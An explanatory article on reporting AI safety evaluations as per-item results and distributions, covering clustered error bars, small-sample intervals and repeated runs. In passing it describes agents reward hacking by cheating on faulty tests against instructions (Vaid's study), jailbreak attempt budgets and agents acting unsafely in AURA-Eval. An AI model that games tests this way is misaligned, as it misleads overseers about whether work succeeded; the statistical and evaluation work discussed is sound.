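# Reporting safety experiments item by item and as distributions

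## What does an average safety score leave out?

A safety evaluation is an experiment that measures how often an AI system behaves in ways its developers or an outside tester consider harmful. Most safety evaluations test language models, which write text in reply to text and run chatbots and software agents. A tester gives the model a fixed set of test cases, such as requests for help with a crime, and decides whether each response is acceptable. The tester then reports one number, usually the share of responses that were unsafe or the share that were safe.

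An average safety score is easy to print and compare across models, but quite different patterns of behaviour can have the same average. Reporting an experiment item by item means showing the result on each test case, and reporting it as a distribution means showing how the results spread over test cases, repeated attempts, wordings and so on. The methods come mostly from ordinary statistics: error bars that allow for related test cases, before-and-after comparisons for each test case, plots with one point per test case, ranges over repetitions, percentiles beside the mean, and published raw records.

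### From a test case to a score

The basic unit is the item, which is one question, prompt, scenario or agent task. Testers often insert every item into the same fixed wording and format, called a prompt template. A run is one response to an item, or one attempt if the item is an agent task. A language model picks each word or word fragment at random from a set of weighted options, so the same item can get a refusal on one run and working instructions on the next. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. "Seed" can also mean the number that fixes the random choices in training a model.

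A judge then classifies the response as safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a simple program, or another language model with written grading instructions. The aggregate score is the mean of all the verdicts. If the tester runs an item several times, it also has a per-item rate, the share of its runs that the judge classified as unsafe. Many experiments run each item only once, so they have only a yes or a no for each item.

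A system card is the safety and capability report that a developer issues with a model. The one Anthropic published in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a typical aggregate score. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. The overall harmless response rate was 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points.

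A plus-or-minus figure normally involves the variance, the standard error and the confidence interval, which a small invented example can illustrate. A tester runs 100 unrelated items once each, and the judge finds 10 responses unsafe. If an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one scores 0, the mean is 0.10. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Ten scores lie 0.9 away and ninety lie 0.1 away, so the variance is (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09. The standard error is roughly how far the mean would move if the tester repeated the experiment with 100 fresh items. It equals the square root of the variance divided by the number of items, which is √(0.09 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, from 4.1% to 15.9%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, intervals built this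 way would contain the true value about 95% of the time.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends these formulas for language model evaluations. Miller treats the items as a random sample from an infinite population of similar questions, and "true value" means the model's average over that population. Safety testers seldom draw their items at random, so the population is a useful but somewhat artificial assumption.

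### Two meanings of a 10% unsafe rate

Two models with the same 10% unsafe rate can fail in very different ways. An erratic model might fail one time in ten on each item, while a blind-spot model always fails on one item in ten and never on the rest. With one run on each of 100 items, both would produce about 10 unsafe responses, and the tester could not tell which kind of model had produced them.

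The standard error does not distinguish the two models either. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from differences between items and a part that comes from chance within each item. The erratic model has a rate of 0.1 on every item, so all of its variance, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, comes from chance. The blind-spot model has a rate of either 0 or 1 on each item, so all of its variance, also 0.09, comes from differences between items. Both models therefore have a standard error of 3 points and an interval from 4.1% to 15.9%.

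Running each item ten times would distinguish the two models. The erratic model would give at least one unsafe response on about 65 of the 100 items (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The blind-spot model would give unsafe responses on exactly ten items, in all ten runs of each.

The two models also need different remedies. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the US standards agency NIST, argues that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow a targeted fix, while failures that land on different tasks each time do not. The comment is about agents that fail to complete tasks, but the reasoning also applies to harm. The developer of the blind-spot model can read the ten bad items, look for a shared topic or phrasing, add training examples or a filter for it, and test again. The erratic model's bad items have no such pattern to find, so its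 developer needs something that acts on every response, such as a check on all outputs or a person who approves consequential actions. Repeating a refused request gains a user nothing with the blind-spot model, but with the erratic model it gives them a 65% chance of an unsafe answer to any request on the list within ten tries.

Blind spots are not necessarily preferable. A developer can make a targeted fix only if the failing items have something recognisable in common, and ten unrelated failures would offer little to generalise from. Those ten items may also be the most dangerous in the set.

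Some scoring rules are sensitive to the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The attacker has a budget of n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. With a budget of ten plain repetitions, the erratic model would succeed on about 35% of items and the blind-spot model on 90%. (OpenAI's attackers adjust their strategy as they go, so its own results will not follow such simple arithmetic.)

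Real models mix the two patterns. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The runs varied in seed and in temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The judge labelled 83.1% of responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as full compliance. The label stayed the same across all 20 runs for 68% of the prompts and varied for the rest.

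Larsen also sorted the prompts by topic, using keywords. The 112 requests about copyrighted material drew full compliance 45.9% of the time, and for nine in ten of them no single label covered 80% of the runs. That rate is equivalent to full compliance on about 51 prompts, while the overall rate of 5.9% across 876 prompts is equivalent to about 52. If both figures come from the same model and judge, as they appear to, copyright requests account for nearly all the full compliance in the experiment. Partial answers must have extended to other topics, since there were too many to come from the copyright requests alone. A reader who saw only the 5.9% could not tell that full compliance was concentrated in one topic and inconsistent within it, and might well assume that the model occasionally explains how to build a bomb.

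Anthropic's figure of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 was almost two points below that of the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the gap to a single policy area, illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades this test conservatively and counted many such replies as failures even though they discouraged drug use. Under the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat product (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the rate was 99.53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an overall rate that was again slightly below that of Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

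### An invented example

The calculations in later sections use one invented data set. A team writes 40 scenarios in which a user asks a model for something harmful, and words each scenario in five ways, which makes 200 prompts. It runs each prompt once before and once after a safety intervention, meaning any change that should make the model safer, such as further training, a new system prompt or a filter. Here the intervention is further training. The same judge scores both rounds.

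| | Safe after | Unsafe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Safe before | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

After the intervention, the number of unsafe prompts falls from 40 of 200 (20%) to 28 (14%). A conventional report would give those two percentages and perhaps the six-point difference. It would leave out that 26 prompts went from unsafe to safe and 14 went from safe to unsafe, so the verdict changed on 40 prompts in total, a flip rate of 20%. Half of the 28 prompts that are unsafe after the intervention were safe before it.

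The two averages don't determine these numbers. The same fall from 20% to 14% would result if 12 prompts had become safe and no others had changed, which would be a modest and harmless improvement. It would also result if all 40 unsafe prompts had become safe and 28 others had become unsafe, in which case the intervention would mostly have shifted the unsafe responses to different prompts.

The table can't show whether training caused the 14 new failures or the model was always erratic on those prompts and happened to behave well the first time, because each prompt was run only once before training and once after. The 200 prompts also provide less evidence than 200 independent prompts would, because the five wordings of each scenario form a cluster, a group of items with a common origin whose results tend to move together. Since the team tested the same prompts twice, it can calculate the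 change on each prompt, called a paired difference, which usually gives a more precise estimate than comparing the two averages.

### Where the variation comes from

Had the team repeated its experiment, the six points might have been three or nine, and for several separate reasons.

An average safety score does not show how the result would change if the test had used other items. OpenAI, for example, built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The level of a score on such a set depends at least as much on the choice of prompts as on the model.

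An average safety score leaves out the other responses the same model might have given to the same items. Many safety benchmarks treat one response per prompt as representative. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) disputes this assumption, and Larsen's 32% makes it hard to defend, at least for small models.

An average safety score leaves out how much the scores might change if the instructions were worded differently. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), seven models rated inputs as safe or unsafe under differently worded instructions. The standard deviation of the unsafe score for the same input averaged between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were also wrong more often on the inputs whose scores varied most.

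An average safety score can hide how much the results for individual prompts depend on the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports an example from a test of general answer quality, not safety. Replacing one judge model with another moved the average by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Rerunning the original judge setup some months later changed the outcome on about 19% of prompts, so about half of the 38.3% may not be due to the new judge.

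Finally, training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training again on the same data with another seed gives a model that behaves somewhat differently. The invented team trained only one model, so its six-point difference may be partly due to chance in that run and not only to the method.

The largest source of variance differs from one test to another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated each source's share for 141 model responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judge models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt alone for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key rather than a judge, differences between items accounted for about 80%. The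 safety sample covers only 36 prompts, and the exact shares would surely change with other judges. But in the safety test and a second one on political content, the usual standard errors understated the uncertainty, as they were 53–70% smaller than those that took the other sources into account.

Each reporting practice exposes one or more of these sources.

| Source of variation | In the invented example | Practices that expose it |
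|---|---|---|
| Items | 40 scenarios out of all those the team could have written | Clustered standard errors, paired differences, per-item plots, quantile summaries (cut points such as the median and the 90th percentile) |
| Run | One response per prompt, before and after | Repeated runs with different seeds, per-item rates |
| Wording | Five wordings per scenario, one template | Ranges over prompt templates, results by wording |
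| Judge | One judge for all 400 responses | A second judge on the same responses |
| Trained model | One model from one round of training | Ranges over training seeds |

Releasing per-item outputs, the stored record of each input, response, verdict and settings, helps with several rows of the table. An outsider can regroup the items, redo the pairing or score the old responses with a new judge. The outputs cannot make up for runs the team never did or models it never trained.

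## How wide should error bars be when test items are related?

An error bar is a range around a score, and its proper width depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular items in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar items. The same average can estimate either, but with different uncertainty. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from variation in the model's responses, while uncertainty about generalized accuracy also comes from which items are in the test.

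The invented blind-spot model always fails on the same ten of 100 items, so its unsafe rate is exactly 10% every time a tester reruns them. As a measure of the model's behavior on those items, the score has no error. Its standard error of 3 points applies only when the score is used to estimate the unsafe rate on similar items in general, since another 100 might contain seven blind spots or thirteen. For the erratic model, the standard error is 3 points in both cases.

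NIST found the same pattern in real results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The ordinary formula's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a test's questions without the test being good evidence that they differ on such questions in general.

It matters that test items are related only when a claim extends beyond the test. A developer who has patched a model against 50 known jailbreak prompts may only want to know whether it now resists those 50, in which case five wordings of one scenario count as five items. Most safety claims are broader. "The model rarely helps with weapons", for example, covers requests that were not in the test. For such a claim, five wordings of one scenario give much less evidence of how the model would handle a new scenario than five separate scenarios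 would.

### From the ordinary standard error to the clustered one

Miller starts from the mean of n scores, s̄ = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n. The variance of a sum of unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the mean is therefore n × Var(s) / n², or Var(s) / n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

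The tester has to estimate Var(s) from the scores, usually by adding up the squared deviations from s̄ and dividing by n − 1 instead of n, because scores lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the population's. With 100 items, this correction raises a standard error from 3.00 points to 3.02. If every score is 0 or 1, the standard error without the correction is √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n).

If items are related, the variance of their sum has an additional part, the covariance of each pair. Two items have a positive covariance if their scores tend to be above the mean together and below it together. Miller assumes that clusters are independent of each other, so only pairs within a cluster contribute, and estimates each pair's covariance by the product of the two deviations:

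SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every pair of different items in the same cluster, counted in both orders. A quicker way to get practically the same number is to add up the deviations within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n.

If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out on average and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all the scores in a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. Real tests fall in between, as Miller found by measuring Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each maths question in several languages.

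| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Clustering multiplies the variance by the square of the ratio. For DROP, that square is about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions measure the score about as precisely as 1,030 unrelated questions would. RACE-H loses little precision, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage, while DROP has about 16. None of the three is a safety test, but safety testers create related items in similar ways, by translating, rewording and varying a smaller number of originals.

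### The invented example with its clusters

Before the intervention, 40 of the invented team's 200 prompts (40 scenarios in five wordings each) were unsafe. The ordinary standard error of this 20% rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 points. Scenarios average one unsafe wording out of five, so a scenario's total deviation is its number of unsafe wordings minus one. Suppose the 40 unsafe prompts were distributed across the scenarios as follows.

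| Unsafe wordings (of 5) | Scenarios | Total deviation | Squared, times scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | −1 | 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| All | 40 | | 96 |

The clustered standard error is √96 / 200, or 4.9 points. The 95% interval grows from 14.5–25.5% to 10.4–29.6%.

A shortcut from survey statistics gives the same answer without the table. If every cluster has m items and any two items in a cluster have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Each item shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ times the item's own variance. In the table, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Clustering therefore triples the variance and multiplies the standard error by √3, and the 200 prompts give about as much precision as 67 unrelated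 ones.

The shortcut also shows that if the team can run more prompts, it should add scenarios rather than wordings. Doubling the wordings from five to ten per scenario would only reduce the standard error from 4.9 to 4.7 points, and no number of wordings could bring it below 4.5. Doubling the scenarios to 80 would take the same number of prompts and reduce the standard error to 3.5.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked this arithmetic against a small maths model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each question from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the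 true score only 51% of the time. A ten-point gap between two models on a ten-template test could easily be noise.

### What counts as a cluster

To use the formula, the tester must decide which items belong together, and the choice is not always obvious. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2023), the economics paper that Miller cites for the method, Abadie and colleagues say researchers should cluster if they sampled whole groups from a larger population of groups or assigned a treatment to whole groups. Correlation within a group is not a sufficient reason to cluster.

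Safety testers can identify the clusters by considering what they would replace if they built the test again. The cluster is the scenario if they would write new scenarios and reword each one, or the harmful request if they translate each request into seven languages. Policy areas such as weapons or fraud usually are not clusters, because a new version of the test would cover the same areas in the same proportions.

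Qiu simulated tests using MATH-500, a set of maths problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each test took all its problems from 12 combinations, the standard deviation of the score was 2.87 times as large as with a fixed mix, close to the 3.14 that the design effect predicted with the combinations as clusters. Despite this apparent evidence of clustering, a tester who always uses the same mix doesn't need wider error bars, because the ordinary intervals already covered the true score 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

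#### Source trajectories

Agent tests often derive many items from one recorded session, or trajectory. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut such recordings at a moment when the agent has to make a risky decision and ask a model for the next thought and action. They then vary the situation. In one recording, the user wants the computer shut down at midnight while a video editor is running. In variants, the computer is moving a database, or the shutdown happens without a warning prompt. Most situations also have a counterpart in which the agent can safely do what the user asked. The final data set's 1,249 rows come from only 152 recordings, about eight rows each.

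Shang and colleagues therefore treat the recording as the cluster. (They call the recordings seeds, but these are unrelated to random seeds.) They use a bootstrap, which imitates repetitions of an experiment by resampling its data. For each model, they draw recordings at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, take all the rows from each draw, and recalculate the unsafe rates. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient here for estimating a difference between two rates with unequal numbers of rows per recording.

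Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 26.8% of situations without a safe way to fulfil the request and in 7.0% of those with one. The difference is 19.8 points, with a clustered interval from 14.3 to 25.6. Treating the rows as unrelated would have given an interval of roughly 15.8 to 23.8, so the clustered interval is about 1.4 times as wide. The extra width doesn't change the conclusion, since the difference was positive for all 20 models and no interval included zero. Rankings are less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had overall unsafe rates of 18.8%, 19.4% and 19.7%, which are almost certainly too close to rank using 152 recordings.

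The loss can be far greater when testers repeat a few tasks under many conditions. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, studied whether security tests help models write code that is both secure and functional. They collected 2,705 trajectories from only 31 tasks, which they ran with several models and methods, five times each, and they used the task as the unit of analysis. Showing a model all the visible tests in advance raised the success rate by 19.3 points on average, yet no comparison between methods reached the conventional 5% significance level after correction for multiple testing. If they had treated the 2,705 trajectories as independent, a difference of that size would have looked clearly significant.

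#### Networks of agents

Agents that interact can form much larger clusters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents that write code. Each problem included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and showed every agent the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 live agents. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share reached 12%.

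These agents are more strongly related than five wordings of a scenario because they influence one another. A single early cheat can raise the count across a whole network. The experiment also assigned conditions by network, so the honest agents in a network either all warned or all stayed silent. Under Abadie and colleagues' rule, both facts mean that each network should be treated as a cluster.

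The statistical methods that Vaid describes do not use it. The tests compare conditions within each problem, which accounts for differences in difficulty. The pooled model allows for differences between problems and between experiments. The error bars on the charts are Wilson intervals (explained below) and treat agents as independent. Vaid also counts each agent again in every round, so 2,292 live agents are counted as 9,167.

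Each bar in the chart of the network results represents 764 agents, or four networks. For a share of 30%, 764 independent agents give an interval of about 3 points either way. If the correlation between agents in the same network were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 190 × 0.05 = 10.5, and the interval would extend more than 10 points either way. Allowing for the small number of networks would widen it further. The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.05.

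Vaid seems aware of the problem in at least one place. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. If the 764 agents on each side were independent, that gap would be more than three standard errors. Yet Vaid says the design had little power to detect it, which makes sense only if each network counts as one observation. The broad finding that cheating spreads between neighbours looks safer, because 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most of Vaid's other experiments avoid this problem because they showed separate agents a prepared record of their teammates' work.

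### When there are too few clusters

Clustering by network is the right choice for Vaid's experiment, but four clusters are too few for the clustered formula to work well. The formula uses the clusters in the test to estimate how much clusters differ from one another, and with only a handful of them, the clustered standard error tends to be too small. In the worst case, when all the items come from one cluster, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is exactly zero.

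Qiu tested how the number of clusters affects a bootstrap over whole clusters, similar to that of Shang and colleagues. On GSM-Symbolic, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Qiu repeated the test with 40-task samples from SWE-bench Verified, a coding-agent benchmark whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. There, the intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

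There is no agreed minimum number of clusters. Cameron and Miller's (a different Miller) *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015), a standard reference in econometrics, says that "few" can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50 clusters, even when the clusters are equal in size. By that standard, the 40 scenarios in the invented example are borderline, and many agent evaluations have too few.

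One of several statistical corrections, CR2, enlarges the deviations because measuring them from the sample's own mean tends to make them too small. For an average over G equal clusters, it multiplies the variance by G / (G − 1). Testers usually also replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution. Together, the two changes widen the interval by only about 5% for 40 scenarios, from ±9.6 to ±10.0 points, but would widen it by nearly 90% for four networks.

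Another correction, the wild cluster bootstrap, randomly flips the sign of each cluster's total deviation many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. Four clusters allow only 16 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, and even a very large effect can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

Both corrections still depend on the clusters in the test. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as a pilot or the published results of earlier models, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With ten GSM-Symbolic templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Using the pilot's ρ of 0.74 widened it to 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured, and raised coverage to at least 93%. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of three earlier systems were enough for a good prediction for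 a typical new one. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot needed at least 15 source questions to be reliable and took more model calls than a full evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the tester reuses ρ.

The method failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%. This matters for safety work because jailbreak tests that give an attacker a fixed number of attempts use the same kind of score. The correlation also varies between models, so a ρ from an old model may not suit a new one, particularly if the new one has had different safety training.

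The usual clustered standard error is too large when a test includes most of the clusters that exist, because the missing ones can't change the score much. This could apply to a test that covers eight of an operator's ten deployed tools. It rarely applies to scenarios, since a tester can always write more.

### Small tests and zero counts

Even for unrelated items, the interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the Central Limit Theorem, under which the mean of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. On a 20-question tool-use test, some of the 1.96-standard-error intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

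To measure the problem, they simulated evaluations with known true success rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in total. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The ordinary 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often in smaller tests. The bootstrap was also unreliable. In a second simulation, with related items, intervals from both the ordinary and the clustered formula contained the true rate too rarely in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every size.

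The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all true rates, and the formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%, where safety scores tend to lie. For example, if a model's true unsafe rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no unsafe responses in a test with 100 independent items is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. When that happens, the ordinary formula gives 0% plus or minus zero, which excludes the true rate. Its 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

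Bowyer and colleagues discuss three replacements, each of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, excludes a candidate rate only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or a count at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5% at that rate. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and updates on the results. After S unsafe responses in N items, the rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

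| 95% interval | 0 unsafe of 50 | 10 unsafe of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–0% | 4.1–15.9% |
| Wilson | 0–7.1% | 5.5–17.4% |
| Exact | 0–7.1% | 4.9–17.6% |
| Bayesian | 0.05–7.0% | 5.6–17.5% |

The exact upper limit for no unsafe responses in 50 runs is the rate p at which (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives 7.1%. A tester who reports "0% unsafe" on 50 items has therefore not ruled out a rate of one unsafe response in 15. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, they would need 367 independent items with no failures.

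Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. For a claim that a danger is rare, an interval that is too wide is arguably better than one that is too narrow, and the exact interval's coverage never falls below its stated level. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that an unsafe rate of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%, which few people believe. With 50 items, this assumption hardly affects the result.

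None of these three intervals allows for clusters. If the 50 runs were ten scenarios in five wordings each, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results, because all 50 scores are identical, but can still calculate upper limits. The limit would be 7% if the wordings were unrelated. If the five wordings of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent observations and the limit would be 31%. With a ρ of 0.5, borrowed from another test, the 50 runs are worth about 17 independent runs and the limit is about 20%.

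### Standard errors or confidence intervals?

Testers also disagree about what to print once they have a suitable standard error. Miller recommends putting it in parentheses under each score, as is common in other sciences, together with the number of questions and, where relevant, the number of clusters. A reader can then calculate a confidence interval at any level or combine the results of two reports.

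In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo objects to using the standard error as an error bar. A bar of one standard error either way has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, yet readers tend to treat bars that do not overlap as proof of a difference. Arawjo wants developers to draw 95% intervals and label them, and finds that few do. On its leaderboard, Scale AI calls its bars only a "range". Anthropic said some of its bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but not whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The evaluation organisation METR did label its 95% intervals clearly.

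The choice of error bars can change how a reader interprets the invented example, in which the unsafe rate was 20% before the intervention and 14% after it. Bars of one ordinary standard error would run from 17.2% to 22.8% and from 11.5% to 16.5%. They do not overlap, so a reader would probably see a clear improvement. Clustered 95% intervals, with ρ = 0.5 in both rounds, would run from 10.4% to 29.6% and from 5.7% to 22.3%, overlapping for most of their length.

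Checking whether two intervals overlap is not a reliable test either. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. The invented team should instead put an interval around the change itself, using paired differences clustered by scenario.

For most scores, a report can follow both recommendations by giving standard errors in the table and labelled intervals on the chart. Near 0% or 100%, the standard error alone is not enough. A score of "0% (0%)" looks certain, and a reader can't work out the upper limit of 7% without knowing that the test had 50 independent items.

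## How much does the result change when the experiment is run again?

Running a safety test again can mean asking the same model for new responses to the same items, moving the test to different hardware or software, or training the model again with another seed and testing the new copy. Which of these matters depends on the claim. A company about to release a particular model needs to know how much that model's responses vary on the systems its customers will use. A researcher who says that a training method makes models safer also needs to know whether a second model trained the same way would be safer.

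### Variance between items and within items

Let x be an item's true unsafe rate, the share of unsafe responses the model would give over endless runs. A single run scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its variance around x is x(1 − x). By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, the variance of one score on a randomly chosen item is the sum of two parts:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

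Var(x) is the between-item part, which measures how much the true rates differ. E[x(1 − x)] is the within-item part, the average chance variation on each item. If the tester runs each of n items K times and scores each item by its average, only the within-item part shrinks:

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K) / n

Miller considers a case where the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance within items is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Running each item K times instead of once multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K) / 3.

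| Runs per item | Reduction in variance | Standard error with 100 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5/9 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 2.9 |

Adding items has no such limit. Going from 100 items to 200 halves the variance, while running the same 100 items twice takes as many responses but cuts it by only a third. Extra runs make most sense when new items are hard to write, as with agent scenarios, or when the tester wants to know the per-item rates. They would not reduce the variance at all for the invented blind-spot model. For the erratic model, whose failures are all due to chance, K runs would divide the variance by K.

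Repeated runs of one item form a cluster. If a tester ran Miller's 100 items six times each and treated the 600 responses as independent, the standard error would be 2.0 points instead of 3.3.

Two runs per item are enough to estimate how much of the variance is within items and how much is between them. Two runs of an item with rate x differ with probability 2x(1 − x), so the within-item part is half the share of items on which they differ. Suppose the invented team, whose trained model was unsafe on 28 of 200 prompts, reruns the prompts without changing anything. The total is again 28, but only 18 prompts are unsafe both times. Ten are unsafe only in the first run and ten only in the second, so the runs differ on 20 prompts, or 10%, and the within-item part is 0.05. The total variance is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12, which leaves 0.07 between items. Averaging the two runs therefore reduces the variance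 by about a fifth, and averaging endlessly many runs would reduce it by about two-fifths. The rerun also helps the team interpret the 40 verdicts that changed between the rounds before and after training, because 20 changed here without any training.

### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

Miller advises against removing the within-item variance by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most probable next word. In a test where the model's first word determines the verdict, an item with a 60% chance of an unsafe response becomes unsafe every time, and one with a 40% chance becomes safe every time. Rates that were spread evenly between 0 and 1 become an equal mix of 0s and 1s, and the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run has the same total variance as before, but extra runs can no longer reduce it.

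Testing at temperature 0 can also shift the average. To adapt another of Miller's examples, suppose the items' unsafe rates are spread evenly between 0 and two-thirds, so that the mean is 33%. At temperature 0, only the quarter of items with rates above one half would be unsafe, and the score would be 25%. The erratic model would look perfectly safe at temperature 0. Such a test is fair for a product that runs at temperature 0, but it can be badly misleading about a product that runs at any other temperature.

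*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same trade-off in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from random sampling at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

When the first word settles the verdict, a tester who can see the model's word probabilities can score each item by its exact rate. This removes the within-item part of the variation without changing the model's behaviour. Most refusals and agent actions are too long for this method.

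### How large the two parts are in practice

Wang's main results come from more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair, Wang calculated the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Where the data included several answers per question, Wang split the variance of that difference into a part due to the choice of questions and a within-item part due to sampling. The within-item part was usually larger. On MATH-500, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth of the standard error due to sampling.

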